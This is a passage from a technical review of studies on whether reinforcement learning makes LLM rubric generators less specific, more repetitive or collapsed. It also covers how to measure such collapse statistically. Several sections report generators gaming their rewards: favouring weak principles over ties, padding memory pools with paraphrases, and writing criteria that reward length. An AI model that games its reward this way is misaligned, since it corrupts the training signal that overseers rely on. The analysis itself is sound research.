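| coherently | 0.4% | 2.7% | +2.3 |
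| every | 1.2% | 0.2% | −1.0 |
| each | 7.1% | 4.3% | −2.8 |
| directly | 4.8% | 1.7% | −3.1 |
| explicitly | 4.8% | 1.6% | −3.2 |
| any | 9.6% | 3.8% | −5.8 |

Words such as "any" and "every" often appear in strict requirements, while "organized" and "practical" describe qualities that suit most answers. But none of the new words became dominant, and even "accurately" appeared in only one in 14 criteria.

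A more direct measure of prompt-specificity is the share of a criterion's content words that also occur in the prompt. This share fell from 27.6 to 24.1 per cent for hard rules and from 10.0 to 7.7 per cent for principles. Principles also became more common, so the overall decline was larger than either of these. Weighted by the mix of criteria on chat, the share fell from about 18 to 14 per cent.

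The generator's instructions don't explain this drift. Liu and Wang used the same instructions for both versions, and these rule out generic criteria about correctness or clarity unless they matter for the particular task, as well as vague adjectives such as "helpful" without something concrete to observe. RUBRIC-ARROW's instructions, by contrast, call for universal principles.

One change in style, the more frequent use of examples, does fit the instructions. They recommend tying vague words to something observable, and the sample criterion in the instructions does this with examples in brackets. The share of criteria with an example rose from 39 to 62 per cent among principles and from 18 to 34 per cent among hard rules. The generator may have learned to follow this advice in form while choosing more generic qualities to illustrate.

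### Fewer ties, but hardly any gain in accuracy

Ties earned no reward and became much rarer. On instruction following, principles decided 43.1 per cent of response pairs after training, up from 35.0 per cent before. These decisions were right only 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.1 per cent for those made by hard rules. A rubric that picks correctly 46.5 per cent of the time has an expected reward of 0.465, so the reward can favour a principle over a tie even when the principle does slightly worse than a coin toss.

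Across all the preference benchmarks that Liu and Wang used, about 41 per cent of pairs tied on hard rules. The principles favoured the right response in 58 to 59 per cent of these ties, which is a useful but weak signal. They may have worked better on the training pairs, which came from another dataset.

Training also appears to have made the principles more numerous but weaker. The average number of principles per rubric in these benchmarks rose from 1.9 to 2.7, while the average gap between a principle's scores for preferred and rejected responses narrowed from 18.7 to 15.9 points out of 100. Overall accuracy rose from 68.1 to 69.1 per cent, but Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so a gain of one point could be chance.

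### Did the matcher exaggerate the loss?

Measured agreement with experts is only as reliable as the matcher, and some of the matcher's decisions are debatable. For the prompt "how to drink water", it found three expert criteria in a rubric from the earlier generator but only one in a rubric from the later one. It accepted a criterion about organised, easy-to-follow presentation as equivalent to the experts' "clear step-by-step structure", but rejected one that required an answer clear and organised enough to follow without specialised knowledge. It also rejected a criterion that required actionable steps, with posture and breath control as examples, although the experts had asked for specific practical details.

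The matcher seems less likely to match a criterion to an expert one if it includes an example. Among hard rules, 37.5 per cent of those with an example matched an expert criterion, compared with 48.4 per cent of those without one. If examples caused the whole gap, their increased use would lower the match rate of hard rules by 1.7 points, most of the small decline on chat. If the same gap applied to principles, their match rate would fall by 2.5 points, about a quarter of the decline. These estimates are rough, because rules with examples may also differ in what they require.

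The matcher therefore probably explains part of the fall in F1, but it can't explain the smaller share of hard rules or the lower overlap with the prompt, since neither measure uses it. Some of the dropped constraints are also hard to explain by phrasing, such as a requirement to write in Spanish when the rubric never mentions Spanish.

Liu and Wang also compared accuracy on the prompts where F1 had fallen by at least 15 points. On the 100 chat prompts in this group, the later generator's rubrics chose the preferred response 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 57.7 per cent for the earlier generator's. On the 39 instruction-following prompts, the later generator's rubrics were less accurate, at 55.6 per cent compared with 59.8 per cent. Both gaps are small, and the second amounts to fewer than two prompts, but they fit a wider pattern in which covering more expert criteria was associated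 with better accuracy on instruction following but made little difference on chat. The expert criteria for a chat prompt may be only one of several reasonable sets, while any good rubric should include a constraint stated in the prompt.

### The effect on models trained with the rubrics

The less specific rubrics did not clearly produce worse policies. Liu and Wang used both versions of the rubrics to provide rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DPO and with GRPO. They averaged the results over several tests of instruction following and chat, including MulDimIF, whose instructions combine several constraints.

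| Training method | Rubric generator | Average score | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53.9 | 51.7 |
| DPO | Before reinforcement | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| DPO | After reinforcement | 57.4 | 56.5 |
| GRPO | Before reinforcement | 56.6 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | After reinforcement | 57.4 | 55.6 |

The averages moved in opposite directions, but MulDimIF scores fell by two to three points with both methods, as one would expect if the rubrics had stopped mentioning some constraints. The result is suggestive at most, because each policy comes from a single training run and because scores on IFBench, which also tests constraints, rose by almost four points under GRPO. When the researchers instead used the rubrics to pick the best of 16 answers, both versions scored 60.3 on MulDimIF.

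### Lost specificity and mode collapse

These results are good evidence that ReVeR's generator lost prompt-specificity, but weaker evidence of mode collapse. The researchers sampled three rubrics for each prompt but compared them with the experts' rubrics, not with each other, so the results don't show whether rubrics for the same prompt became less diverse. They also report only averages for the number of criteria, without a variance.

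The spread of words such as "organized" across prompts suggests that the rubrics became more similar, but it doesn't measure how similar. Two criteria can both require accuracy and still give different examples. The later rubric for drinking water mentions choking and dehydration, which are specific to that topic. A generator can also vary its criteria at random, with little connection to the prompt. Liu and Wang released both versions of the generator, so other researchers could sample rubrics from each and compare them directly.

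The comparison also can't show which part of the training caused the change. The supervised data included a set of instructions with checkable constraints, whereas reinforcement learning used only HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset. More supervised training on HelpSteer2 prompts would have shown whether the new data alone shifted the rubrics. During reinforcement learning, the sampler also made tokens less likely once they had appeared in an output, which could have affected the vocabulary. The explanation based on ties fits the data well, but confirming it would require a second run with a different reward for ties.

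Other systems suggest that the starting point matters at least as much as the reinforcement. Liu and Wang tested two rival 8-billion-parameter generators on the same prompts. Rubric-RM's generator was trained by supervised fine-tuning, while Xu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning for Rubric-ARM. The supervised examples for both came from contrasting a preferred response with a rejected one.

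| Generator | Reinforcement | F1, chat | F1, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | No | 22.8% | 32.2% |
| Rubric-ARM | Yes | 23.6% | 34.9% |
| ReVeR, before | No | 32.1% | 46.3% |
| ReVeR, after | Yes | 27.0% | 38.1% |

Rubric-ARM agreed with the experts slightly more than Rubric-RM did, with higher precision but lower recall. The two are separate systems, so the difference can't be attributed to reinforcement alone, but it doesn't suggest that reinforcement always lowers agreement. ReVeR's agreement may have dropped because it started higher, after a supervised stage that taught it criteria that follow from the task. Even after reinforcement, ReVeR had a higher F1 than either of the other systems.

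### What the EvoRubric audit found

Guan and colleagues followed rubrics through training in EvoRubric, which keeps a memory pool of up to ten discovered criteria for each prompt alongside the fixed base rubric. Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics examined the pools for 20 medical prompts at the end of each of four training epochs, or passes through the data. They measured *effective diversity*:

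$$D=\frac{\text{distinct valid criteria that go beyond the base rubric}}{\text{all criteria in the pools}}.$$

The numerator of effective diversity counted valid criteria with the same meaning only once per prompt. From the end of the first epoch to the end of the fourth, effective diversity fell from 89.19 to 75.16 per cent with the 8B model and from 91.62 to 76.26 per cent with the 14B model.

The published counts make it possible to separate invalid criteria from redundant ones. The table shows the 8B model's combined pools for all 20 prompts after the first, second and final epochs.

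| Criteria in the pools | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct, valid and new | 165 | 172 | 118 |
| Valid but redundant | 18 | 23 | 31 |
| Invalid | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 185 | 199 | 157 |

Effective diversity fell by 14 percentage points, about four because of invalid criteria and the other ten because of redundant ones. The number of distinct criteria per prompt also fell, from about eight to six, after rising slightly at first. These figures come closer to measuring diversity than anything in the ReVeR study, because annotators judged whether criteria for the same prompt had different meanings.

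### How the memory pool complicates the result

The pool contains criteria from earlier epochs, and several rules determine which new ones enter and which old ones leave. It is therefore not a sample of what the generator writes at a given moment, and it can change because of these rules even if the generator stays the same.

One rule removes a criterion once every response shows the desired behaviour, so a pool can shrink as the policy improves. After the second epoch, the 20 pools held 199 of a possible 200 criteria. The later fall to 157 may partly reflect this improvement.

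New criteria also come only from the candidate rubric that agrees most with the others, so the pool could look more uniform than the generator's full output. The audit can't show how much the rejected rubrics varied.

The rules also let paraphrases build up. The validity check looks for redundancy with the base rubric, and the program that adds criteria to the pool rejects only exact copies of existing ones, so a reworded version of a stored criterion can pass both checks. The reward may encourage such rewording. The generator is instructed to return an empty list if the existing criteria already cover everything important, but an empty list earns 0, while a list of valid criteria earns 1 for validity alone.

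Guan and colleagues also compared rubrics outside the pool. On 100 medical prompts with three fixed responses each, a judge preferred EvoRubric's rubrics to those of an untrained generator of the same size in 72 per cent of cases. The judge's standards were professionalism, detail and the ability to separate responses. Because the responses were fixed, the difference must come from the rubrics, so training probably improved them by those standards. The standards don't include variety, though, and a judge looking for detail might favour a longer list. Still, the result suggests that a generator can write better rubrics for individual prompts while the stored criteria become more repetitive.

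### A larger pool with fewer valid criteria

Guan and colleagues trained another 8B model without the validity check and audited the same 20 prompts. Its final pools contained more criteria than those of the model trained with the check (192 compared with 157), but fewer valid ones (117 compared with 149).

| Problem found in the final pools | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with medical facts | 4 | 30 |
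| Duplicates the base rubric | 2 | 15 |
| Demands an irrelevant style | 2 | 10 |
| Rewards length without clinical value | 0 | 10 |
| Cannot be measured | 0 | 5 |
| Trivial | 0 | 5 |
| All invalid criteria | 8 | 75 |

The ten criteria that rewarded length show how a generator can introduce length bias into the reward even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. A policy trained on them would learn to write longer responses.

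Without the check, the share of invalid criteria rose after every epoch, from 12 per cent to 24, 33 and then 39 per cent, compared with a rise from 1 to 5 per cent with the check. The 8B verifier used for the check agreed with the annotators on only 78.5 per cent of decisions, so some mistakes entered the pools and stayed there. Guan and colleagues did not report effective diversity for the model without the check, so its larger pools can't be compared on that measure.

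### Repeated rubrics in RubricRM

*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures within-prompt similarity, but not how reinforcement affects rubric writing. Its model judges pairs of images by first writing a rubric and then scoring both images against it. The model learned to write rubrics through supervised fine-tuning. The later GRPO stage supplied a fixed rubric and trained only the scoring. Because the same weights do both jobs, this stage could have changed the model's rubrics indirectly, but no reward depended on the rubrics it wrote.

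The researchers sampled five rubrics for each instruction at a temperature of 0.7. To compare two rubrics, they paired the most similar criteria and averaged the similarity of the pairs.

| Rubrics compared | Image generation | Image editing |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Different instructions of the same type | 0.597 | 0.651 |
| Instructions of different types | 0.563 | 0.612 |

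Rubrics for the same instruction were clearly more alike than rubrics for different instructions, so they depended on the prompt. The type of instruction made much less difference. If a policy wrote the same rubric for every prompt, the three similarity values would be equal, so comparing them is a useful test for collapse across prompts. Running this test before and after reinforcement would show whether the gaps narrow.

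The weights of matched criteria differed by 0.102 for generation and 0.110 for editing, which Kan and colleagues call small. But the weights in a rubric add up to 1, and the training rubrics averaged 3.9 criteria for generation and 3.2 for editing, so the average weight was about 0.26 or 0.31. The differences are more than a third of that. If the generated rubrics had about as many criteria, the model was fairly consistent about what to assess but less consistent about how much each criterion should count.

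The scoring stage also shows that GRPO can become unstable when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. In an early version, the average reward was high at first but collapsed late in training. Response length grew abruptly, and token entropy drifted upwards before collapsing too. Kan and colleagues attribute the instability to dividing by the group's standard deviation, and they fixed it by ignoring groups whose rewards had a standard deviation below 0.05.

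This instability occurred while the rubrics were fixed, so it doesn't show whether rubrics grew or became more alike. But the same mechanism could affect a rubric generator. In RUBRIC-ARROW, a group of four successful rubrics, one of which earns a bonus for brevity, has a standard deviation of 0.043. A threshold of 0.05 would exclude that group and remove the strong preference for short rubrics created by dividing by the standard deviation.

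### Duplicates across medical cases

Rubrics can also repeat across prompts when the generator hasn't been trained by reinforcement to write them. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted an existing model to write criteria for medical conversations and used reinforcement learning only to train the model that answers the patients. In one version, the generator's prompt included similar cases and criteria retrieved from a collection written by experts, while the other version used no retrieval.

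The researchers compared each criterion with those written for other cases and counted it as a near-duplicate if the Jaccard overlap exceeded 0.85. The near-duplicate rate was 0.08 per cent with retrieval and 1.29 per cent without it. The type-token ratio was higher with retrieval, at 0.107 against 0.070, although that ratio depends on the amount of text as well as its variety.

The threshold catches little except near-verbatim copies. Two criteria that each have 20 different words and share 18 of them have an overlap of only 0.82, which is too low to count. The threshold would also miss generic advice phrased in new words, so a rate near 1 per cent doesn't mean that the remaining criteria were specific to their cases.

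Policies trained with the retrieval-based criteria scored 17.89 on a difficult set of medical conversations, compared with 10.69 for those trained without retrieval. The lower rate of duplication may not have raised the score, since the retrieved examples could have improved the criteria in other ways. Repetition differed sixteenfold between the two versions even though neither used reinforcement to train rubric writing. A high rate of repetition after reinforcement is therefore evidence of an effect only if the same generator had a lower rate before it.

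## What can variance and counts establish about collapse?

Counts can show that a model's outputs have grown or that they are not all identical, but they rarely show whether the content has narrowed. For example, a rubric generator that always writes exactly five criteria may still fit each rubric to its prompt, and one that varies the number widely may reuse the same stock criteria. The main exception is near-zero variance in the token length of free text, which is strong evidence that a model is filling in a template. Otherwise, establishing collapse requires measures of content and enough data to tell a real change from chance.

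### When outputs get longer

A rise in mean length establishes that outputs grew, but by itself it doesn't establish length inflation or length bias.

*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises the wording and weights of criteria during training. The criteria became longer by an average of 13.5, 27.3 and 33.1 per cent on three datasets. In the paper's worked example, the revision added useful detail about what evidence an answer needed and how far its claim could go, but one example can't show that the other added words were equally useful. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, 70.2 per cent of criteria stayed the same, so the average gain of 3.9 words across all criteria amounts to about 13 words for each one that changed.

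A test for length bias has to hold the content fixed. For a rubric generator, a tester could rewrite each criterion at twice the length without changing what it requires, then compute the generator's reward for both versions on the same pairs of responses. If the longer rubrics consistently receive a higher reward, the reward favours length.

The effect of the number of criteria should be tested separately. If the score is a share of the total weight, repeating every criterion once should not change it, so a higher reward for the doubled rubric would be a sign of bias. Repeating only one criterion would not be a fair test, because it would double that criterion's weight.

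It takes less work to compare reward and length among outputs for the same prompt. Pooling outputs from different prompts can mislead. Suppose rubrics for an easy prompt have three or four criteria and pick the right response 60 per cent of the time, while rubrics for a hard prompt have eight or nine and pick it 40 per cent of the time. Shorter rubrics look better overall, even if the longer rubrics do better on each prompt. Comparing within prompts avoids this problem, but longer rubrics may still receive higher rewards because their criteria are better. The comparison is therefore convincing evidence of bias only if the outputs are of similar quality.

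### When the number of criteria changes

Some systems change the number of criteria by design. *Rubricon* (2026) refines rubrics in rounds, adding criteria and then pruning them. In the first round, the additions enlarged the average rubric by 33 to 60 per cent, and pruning then removed 8 to 20 per cent of the enlarged rubric. After two rounds, rubrics were 19 to 82 per cent larger than at the start. Someone who saw only the counts might mistake the effect of this procedure for a change in the generator's behaviour.

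Extra criteria can also measure nothing new. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from RLER, a method in which a generator adds criteria to a list during training. On a task about recognising humour, the generator copied two existing criteria word for word but reversed their sign, so the same feature both earned and lost a point. If the judge scores each original and its copy alike, they cancel out, and the longer list measures less than the shorter one. RLER's pruning rule may not remove the copies, because it depends only on how much each criterion's past rewards varied.

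### When the number stays the same

In ReVeR, the number of criteria barely changed while the criteria became more general. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes RACE, a system in which one model alternates between training as a policy and as a rubric generator. It reports an equally steady number of criteria, but they became more specific. The table gives statistics for RACE's rubrics on 100 fixed prompts.

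| Training step | Readable rubrics | Criteria per rubric | Criteria with a concrete expected value | Criteria that are only a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73% | 5.5 | 10.1% | 20.9% |
| 350 | 79% | 4.9 | 14.7% | 10.4% |
| 700 | 90% | 5.0 | 18.0% | 9.9% |

One prompt was to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The rubrics from steps 50 and 700 had five criteria each. The rubric from step 350 had four, but it was the only one that included the substitution $y=24-x$ and the resulting area formula, $24x-x^2$.

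The criteria figures cover only rubrics that a program could read, which came from 73 prompts at step 50 and 90 at step 700. Part of the change may therefore come from the additional prompts. Even so, the average number of criteria stayed at about five in both systems, while specificity fell in one and apparently rose in the other.

### Two invented generators

The variance of the count can be just as misleading as the mean. A hypothetical *fixed-length generator* has ten suitable criteria for each prompt and writes five of them, chosen at random. For the houseplant question, they might concern overwatering, drainage and pests. A second hypothetical generator, the *stock-list generator*, has only twelve criteria for all prompts, such as accuracy, clarity and a polite tone, and writes a random number of them, from three to nine, for each prompt.

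| | Fixed-length generator | Stock-list generator |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the number of criteria | 0 | 4 |
| Possible rubrics for one prompt | 252 | 3,938 |
| Average criteria shared by two rubrics for the same prompt | 2.5 | 3 |
| Average criteria shared by two rubrics for different prompts | 0 | 3 |

The fixed-length generator has not collapsed, although its count has zero variance. The stock-list generator's count varies, but it has collapsed across prompts, because its rubrics for a houseplant and a tax return come from the same list. A rule that equated low variance with collapse would misclassify both. The reverse rule would also fail, because a generator that always wrote the same five stock criteria would have zero variance too.

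Checking for exact duplicates would also miss the stock-list generator, because it can write almost 4,000 different rubrics. The table's last two rows reveal it, since its rubrics overlap as much across prompts as within them.

Real models can fail in a similar way. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied models that learn by reinforcement to complete tasks in several turns. They describe *template collapse*, in which a model's reasoning varies between samples for one input but hardly depends on what the input is. Their analysis splits the entropy of the reasoning $Z$ in much the same way as the law of total variance splits a variance:

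$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

The last term is the variety of reasoning within each input $X$. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. The entropy that developers usually log measures only the variety within inputs, so it can stay high while the mutual information falls to zero.

To detect this, Wang and colleagues compute the model's probability for a piece of reasoning under each prompt in the batch, then check whether the true prompt gives the highest value. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores its input passes only 1.6 per cent of the time. One of their estimates of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final task performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. The 0.39 correlation is modest and concerns reasoning, not rubrics, but the same test would suit rubrics. The stock-list generator would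 score at chance, and the fixed-length generator would score close to 100 per cent.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for cases where a system is failing but every measurement in use looks normal. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. A developer who monitored only the variance of the count would likewise miss the stock-list generator's failure. Bajaj would class this blindness as incidental, because another available measurement would reveal the failure.

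### What variation can rule out

If a generator writes several rubrics for the same prompt and they have different numbers of criteria, it isn't writing the same rubric every time. If the average number differs between prompts by more than chance would explain, the rubrics depend on the prompt to some extent, because a generator that ignored the prompt would average the same number of criteria for every prompt. Neither finding rules out partial collapse. For example, a generator might write more stock criteria when the prompt is longer.

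Variation in reward supports a similar inference. In RACE, all the candidate rubrics in a group received the same reward in only 4.56 per cent of groups. In each of the other groups, the rubrics can't all have been the same, unless the judge scored identical rubrics differently.

Equal rewards within a group of responses do not establish collapse. During RACE's training, 24.5 per cent of groups had equal rewards, and in 95.5 per cent of those groups every response scored at least 0.8. Such a group could contain eight copies of one answer or eight different good answers.

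### When token length hardly varies

Free text can have almost any length, so ten separately composed answers will rarely match in length. Suppose a model's answers to a prompt average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 60, and their lengths are roughly normally distributed. A given answer has about a 3 per cent chance of falling within two tokens of the average, and ten independent answers have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of all doing so. If a later version of the model produces ten such answers, it is almost certainly following a template.

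Outputs can have similar lengths without mode collapse if they all stopped at a token limit or if the prompt asked for a particular length. A template can also be appropriate, as in a weather report that uses the same sentences each day with new figures. Reading a few outputs should show which of these applies.

The number of criteria is less informative because it has only a few plausible values. If a generator writes four, five or six criteria with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent, three independent rubrics will all have the same number of criteria 16 per cent of the time.

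Moderate or unchanged variance in token length is weak evidence for or against collapse, because it can come from a healthy model or from one that always tells the same story in varying amounts of detail.

### Harmless reasons for variance to fall

Limiting the number of criteria limits how much that number can vary. Kan and colleagues instruct their image judge to select three to five criteria, so the standard deviation of the count can't exceed 1 if the judge follows the instruction. As a generator learns to follow such an instruction more reliably, the variance of its counts will fall without any loss of content.

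A reward for correct formatting can have a larger effect. Suppose 90 per cent of rubrics are well formed and average five criteria with a variance of 1, while the other 10 per cent are malformed and all have 15 items. The overall variance is 9.9. If training removes the malformed rubrics and changes nothing else, the variance falls to 1.

The generator may also produce the same number of criteria each time because that number suits the task. Liu and Wang instruct theirs to prefer the smallest sufficient set of criteria. Their instructions include an example task in which the model must reply only with the word "READY", and its rubric has a single criterion. If every rubric generated for that task had one criterion, the lack of variation would suggest that the generator was working well.

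Whether variance appears to have fallen can depend on the baseline. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the lengths of 1,000 rubrics from each of three steps in building its training set.

| Step | Mean words | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 286.7 | 69.5 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 364.7 | 108.3 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 337.3 | 86.7 | 0.26 |

Between steps 2 and 3, the standard deviation fell by 20 per cent, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance with samples of this size. But it was still higher than at step 1, so someone who compared only the first and last steps would report that lengths had become more varied. The figures also pool rubrics for different queries, so they can't show whether repeated rubrics for one query became more or less alike.

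### Reliable rubrics or collapsed ones?

Measures of content can be ambiguous too. A rubric generator that produces similar rubrics each time is useful for grading, because the same answer should always get the same grade. Researchers therefore often present similarity between repeated rubrics as a strength. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training safer AI agents, had GPT-5.1 write rubrics five times and treated the small differences between their scores as evidence of reliability. Kan and colleagues likewise describe their repeated rubrics as stable.

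A generator that had lost within-prompt diversity would produce the same result. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether other good rubrics exist. Kan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna write rubrics for 400 pairs of images, with the human preference for each pair held fixed. On average, any two of these models shared at least one criterion in 91.5 per cent of cases, but their overlap was only 0.534. This suggests that several sets of criteria can support the same preference.

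A generator that always chooses one of those sets is reliable, but if the others are equally good, it also fits the definition of mode collapse. Always choosing the same set may be harmless when a developer applies the rubrics, but not during reinforcement, which relies on variation.

Agreement is also weak evidence of reliability when the reward encourages it, as in the system by Guan and colleagues. A rise in agreement may then show only that the generator learned to do what was rewarded.

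### How much could be chance?

Estimates of variance are noisy. For $n$ independent values from a normal distribution, the relative standard error of the standard deviation $s$ is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(s)}{\sigma}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation. With 50 values, this is about 10 per cent.

To compare two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), one can divide the later sample's variance by the earlier one's. If the true variances are equal and each sample has 50 values, the ratio falls between 0.57 and 1.76 in 95 per cent of cases. A drop is therefore significant at the 5 per cent level only if the measured variance falls by at least 43 per cent. If the true variance falls by 30 per cent, this test detects the change less than a quarter of the time. If the true variance halves, the test misses the change about one time in three.

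These figures assume normally distributed values, but output lengths are often skewed, with a few very long texts. The error then depends on the *kurtosis* $\kappa$, a measure of how heavy the tails of the distribution are:

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(s)}{\sigma}\approx\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa-1}{n}}.$$

An exponential distribution is strongly skewed and has a kurtosis of 9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. With 50 values, this raises the standard error of the sample standard deviation from 10 to 20 per cent. The variance ratio would then have to fall outside a range of roughly 0.33 to 3.0.

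The estimate is even less precise when the sample includes several rubrics per prompt. Suppose the 50 rubrics consist of five for each of ten prompts, and the generator always writes the same number of criteria for a given prompt. The sample then contains only ten independent values. Even if those are normally distributed, the standard error is 24 per cent and the ratio must fall outside the range 0.25 to 4.0.

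A *clustered bootstrap* estimates the error better in such cases. It draws whole prompts at random, with replacement, and keeps all the rubrics for each prompt from both checkpoints together. Recomputing the result for thousands of draws shows how much it depends on the choice of prompts, but the bootstrap can't make up for having only ten prompts.

A sample variance of zero also doesn't prove that the generator always writes the same number of criteria. If 50 independent rubrics all have five criteria, the generator could still write a different number up to about 6 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence.

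### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Because small samples miss large changes, a failure to find a significant difference doesn't show that diversity hasn't fallen. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that compressing a model does almost no damage, since a small enough evaluation can't detect any.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an *equivalence test* starts by assuming a change large enough to matter. The researcher states in advance the largest change that would be too small to matter, called the margin, and tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual method applies two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one for each direction. This is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

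*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports an equivalence test in which listeners rated two systems on a five-point scale. The average difference was 0.115, with a standard error of 0.069 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The interval fell within the stated margin of ±0.25, so the systems met the test for equivalence. They would have failed with a margin of 0.20, and a researcher who chose the margin after seeing the interval could make almost any result pass.

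The margin therefore needs justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and smaller than the typical disagreement between annotators. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin its data would support, so readers can apply their own standard.

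Suppose a developer would accept losing up to 10 per cent of within-prompt diversity, measured by content. The possible results are as follows.

| 90% interval for the change in diversity | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −25% to −12% | A loss larger than the margin |
| −8% to −1% | A loss, but a negligible one |
| −8% to +3% | Any loss is negligible |
| −18% to +6% | Inconclusive |

Some differences are statistically significant but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 models solved puzzles in English and Korean. The gap was significant for four of them, but it was at most 4.8 percentage points, well within the margin of 10. To rule out collapse, a developer needs to check only the lower end of the interval, because a gain in diversity isn't collapse.

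Equivalence tests need large samples. If two samples of 50 normal values have the same variance, the 90 per cent interval for the ratio of the true variances still runs from 0.62 to 1.61. Narrowing it to between 0.80 and 1.25 would take about 220 independent outputs per checkpoint. Even then, the test would compare only the spread of counts, so the stock-list generator would pass regardless of the content of its criteria. The test is more useful on a measure of content.

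### A study that could support a claim of collapse

A convincing study would start from one supervised checkpoint and train it by reinforcement several times with different random seeds. It could then sample ten rubrics for each of 200 prompts from the starting model and from each of five trained models, 12,000 rubrics in all. The prompts should be new to every model. The instructions, token limit, temperature and other sampling settings should stay the same, and the researchers should report how many rubrics were unreadable at each checkpoint. The study should also include a comparison run with more supervised training on the reinforcement prompts.

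Several seeds are necessary because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, a single fitted model doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Suppose two rubrics are equally good. In half the runs, the generator writes rubric A 80 per cent of the time, and in the other half it writes rubric B 80 per cent of the time. Pooling the runs gives an even split and hides the narrowing. Within each run, two samples match 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an even split. The researchers should therefore measure diversity in each run before averaging. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of all five runs losing diversity would be only about 3 per cent.

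To measure diversity within prompts, the researchers could have annotators or a tested classifier group criteria that mean the same thing, then count the effective number of different criteria for each prompt. To measure diversity across prompts, they could repeat Kan and colleagues' comparison of rubrics for the same prompt and for different prompts at each checkpoint. They could also test whether a separate model can match each rubric to its prompt among 64 candidates. For this test, they should hide names and topic words copied from the prompt, because otherwise a generic criterion such as "answers the question about houseplants clearly" would be easy to match.

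*Model Equality Testing* (2024) checks whether outputs changed at all by testing whether two models' samples on the same prompts could come from the same distribution. Finding a difference wouldn't establish collapse, since the model might only have changed its style. But the paper also simulates how often a test detects a known change, which is worth copying. Before training, the researchers could replace some of the starting model's rubrics with copies of others and see how large a loss must be for their measures to detect it.

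The study also needs to check quality. Experts could rate rubrics from all the models without knowing which model wrote each one. They should look especially closely at the kinds of rubric that the starting model wrote but the trained models don't. The generator has collapsed if those rubrics were as good as the ones that remain and the loss of diversity exceeds the stated margin. If they were vague or mistaken, training has removed errors.
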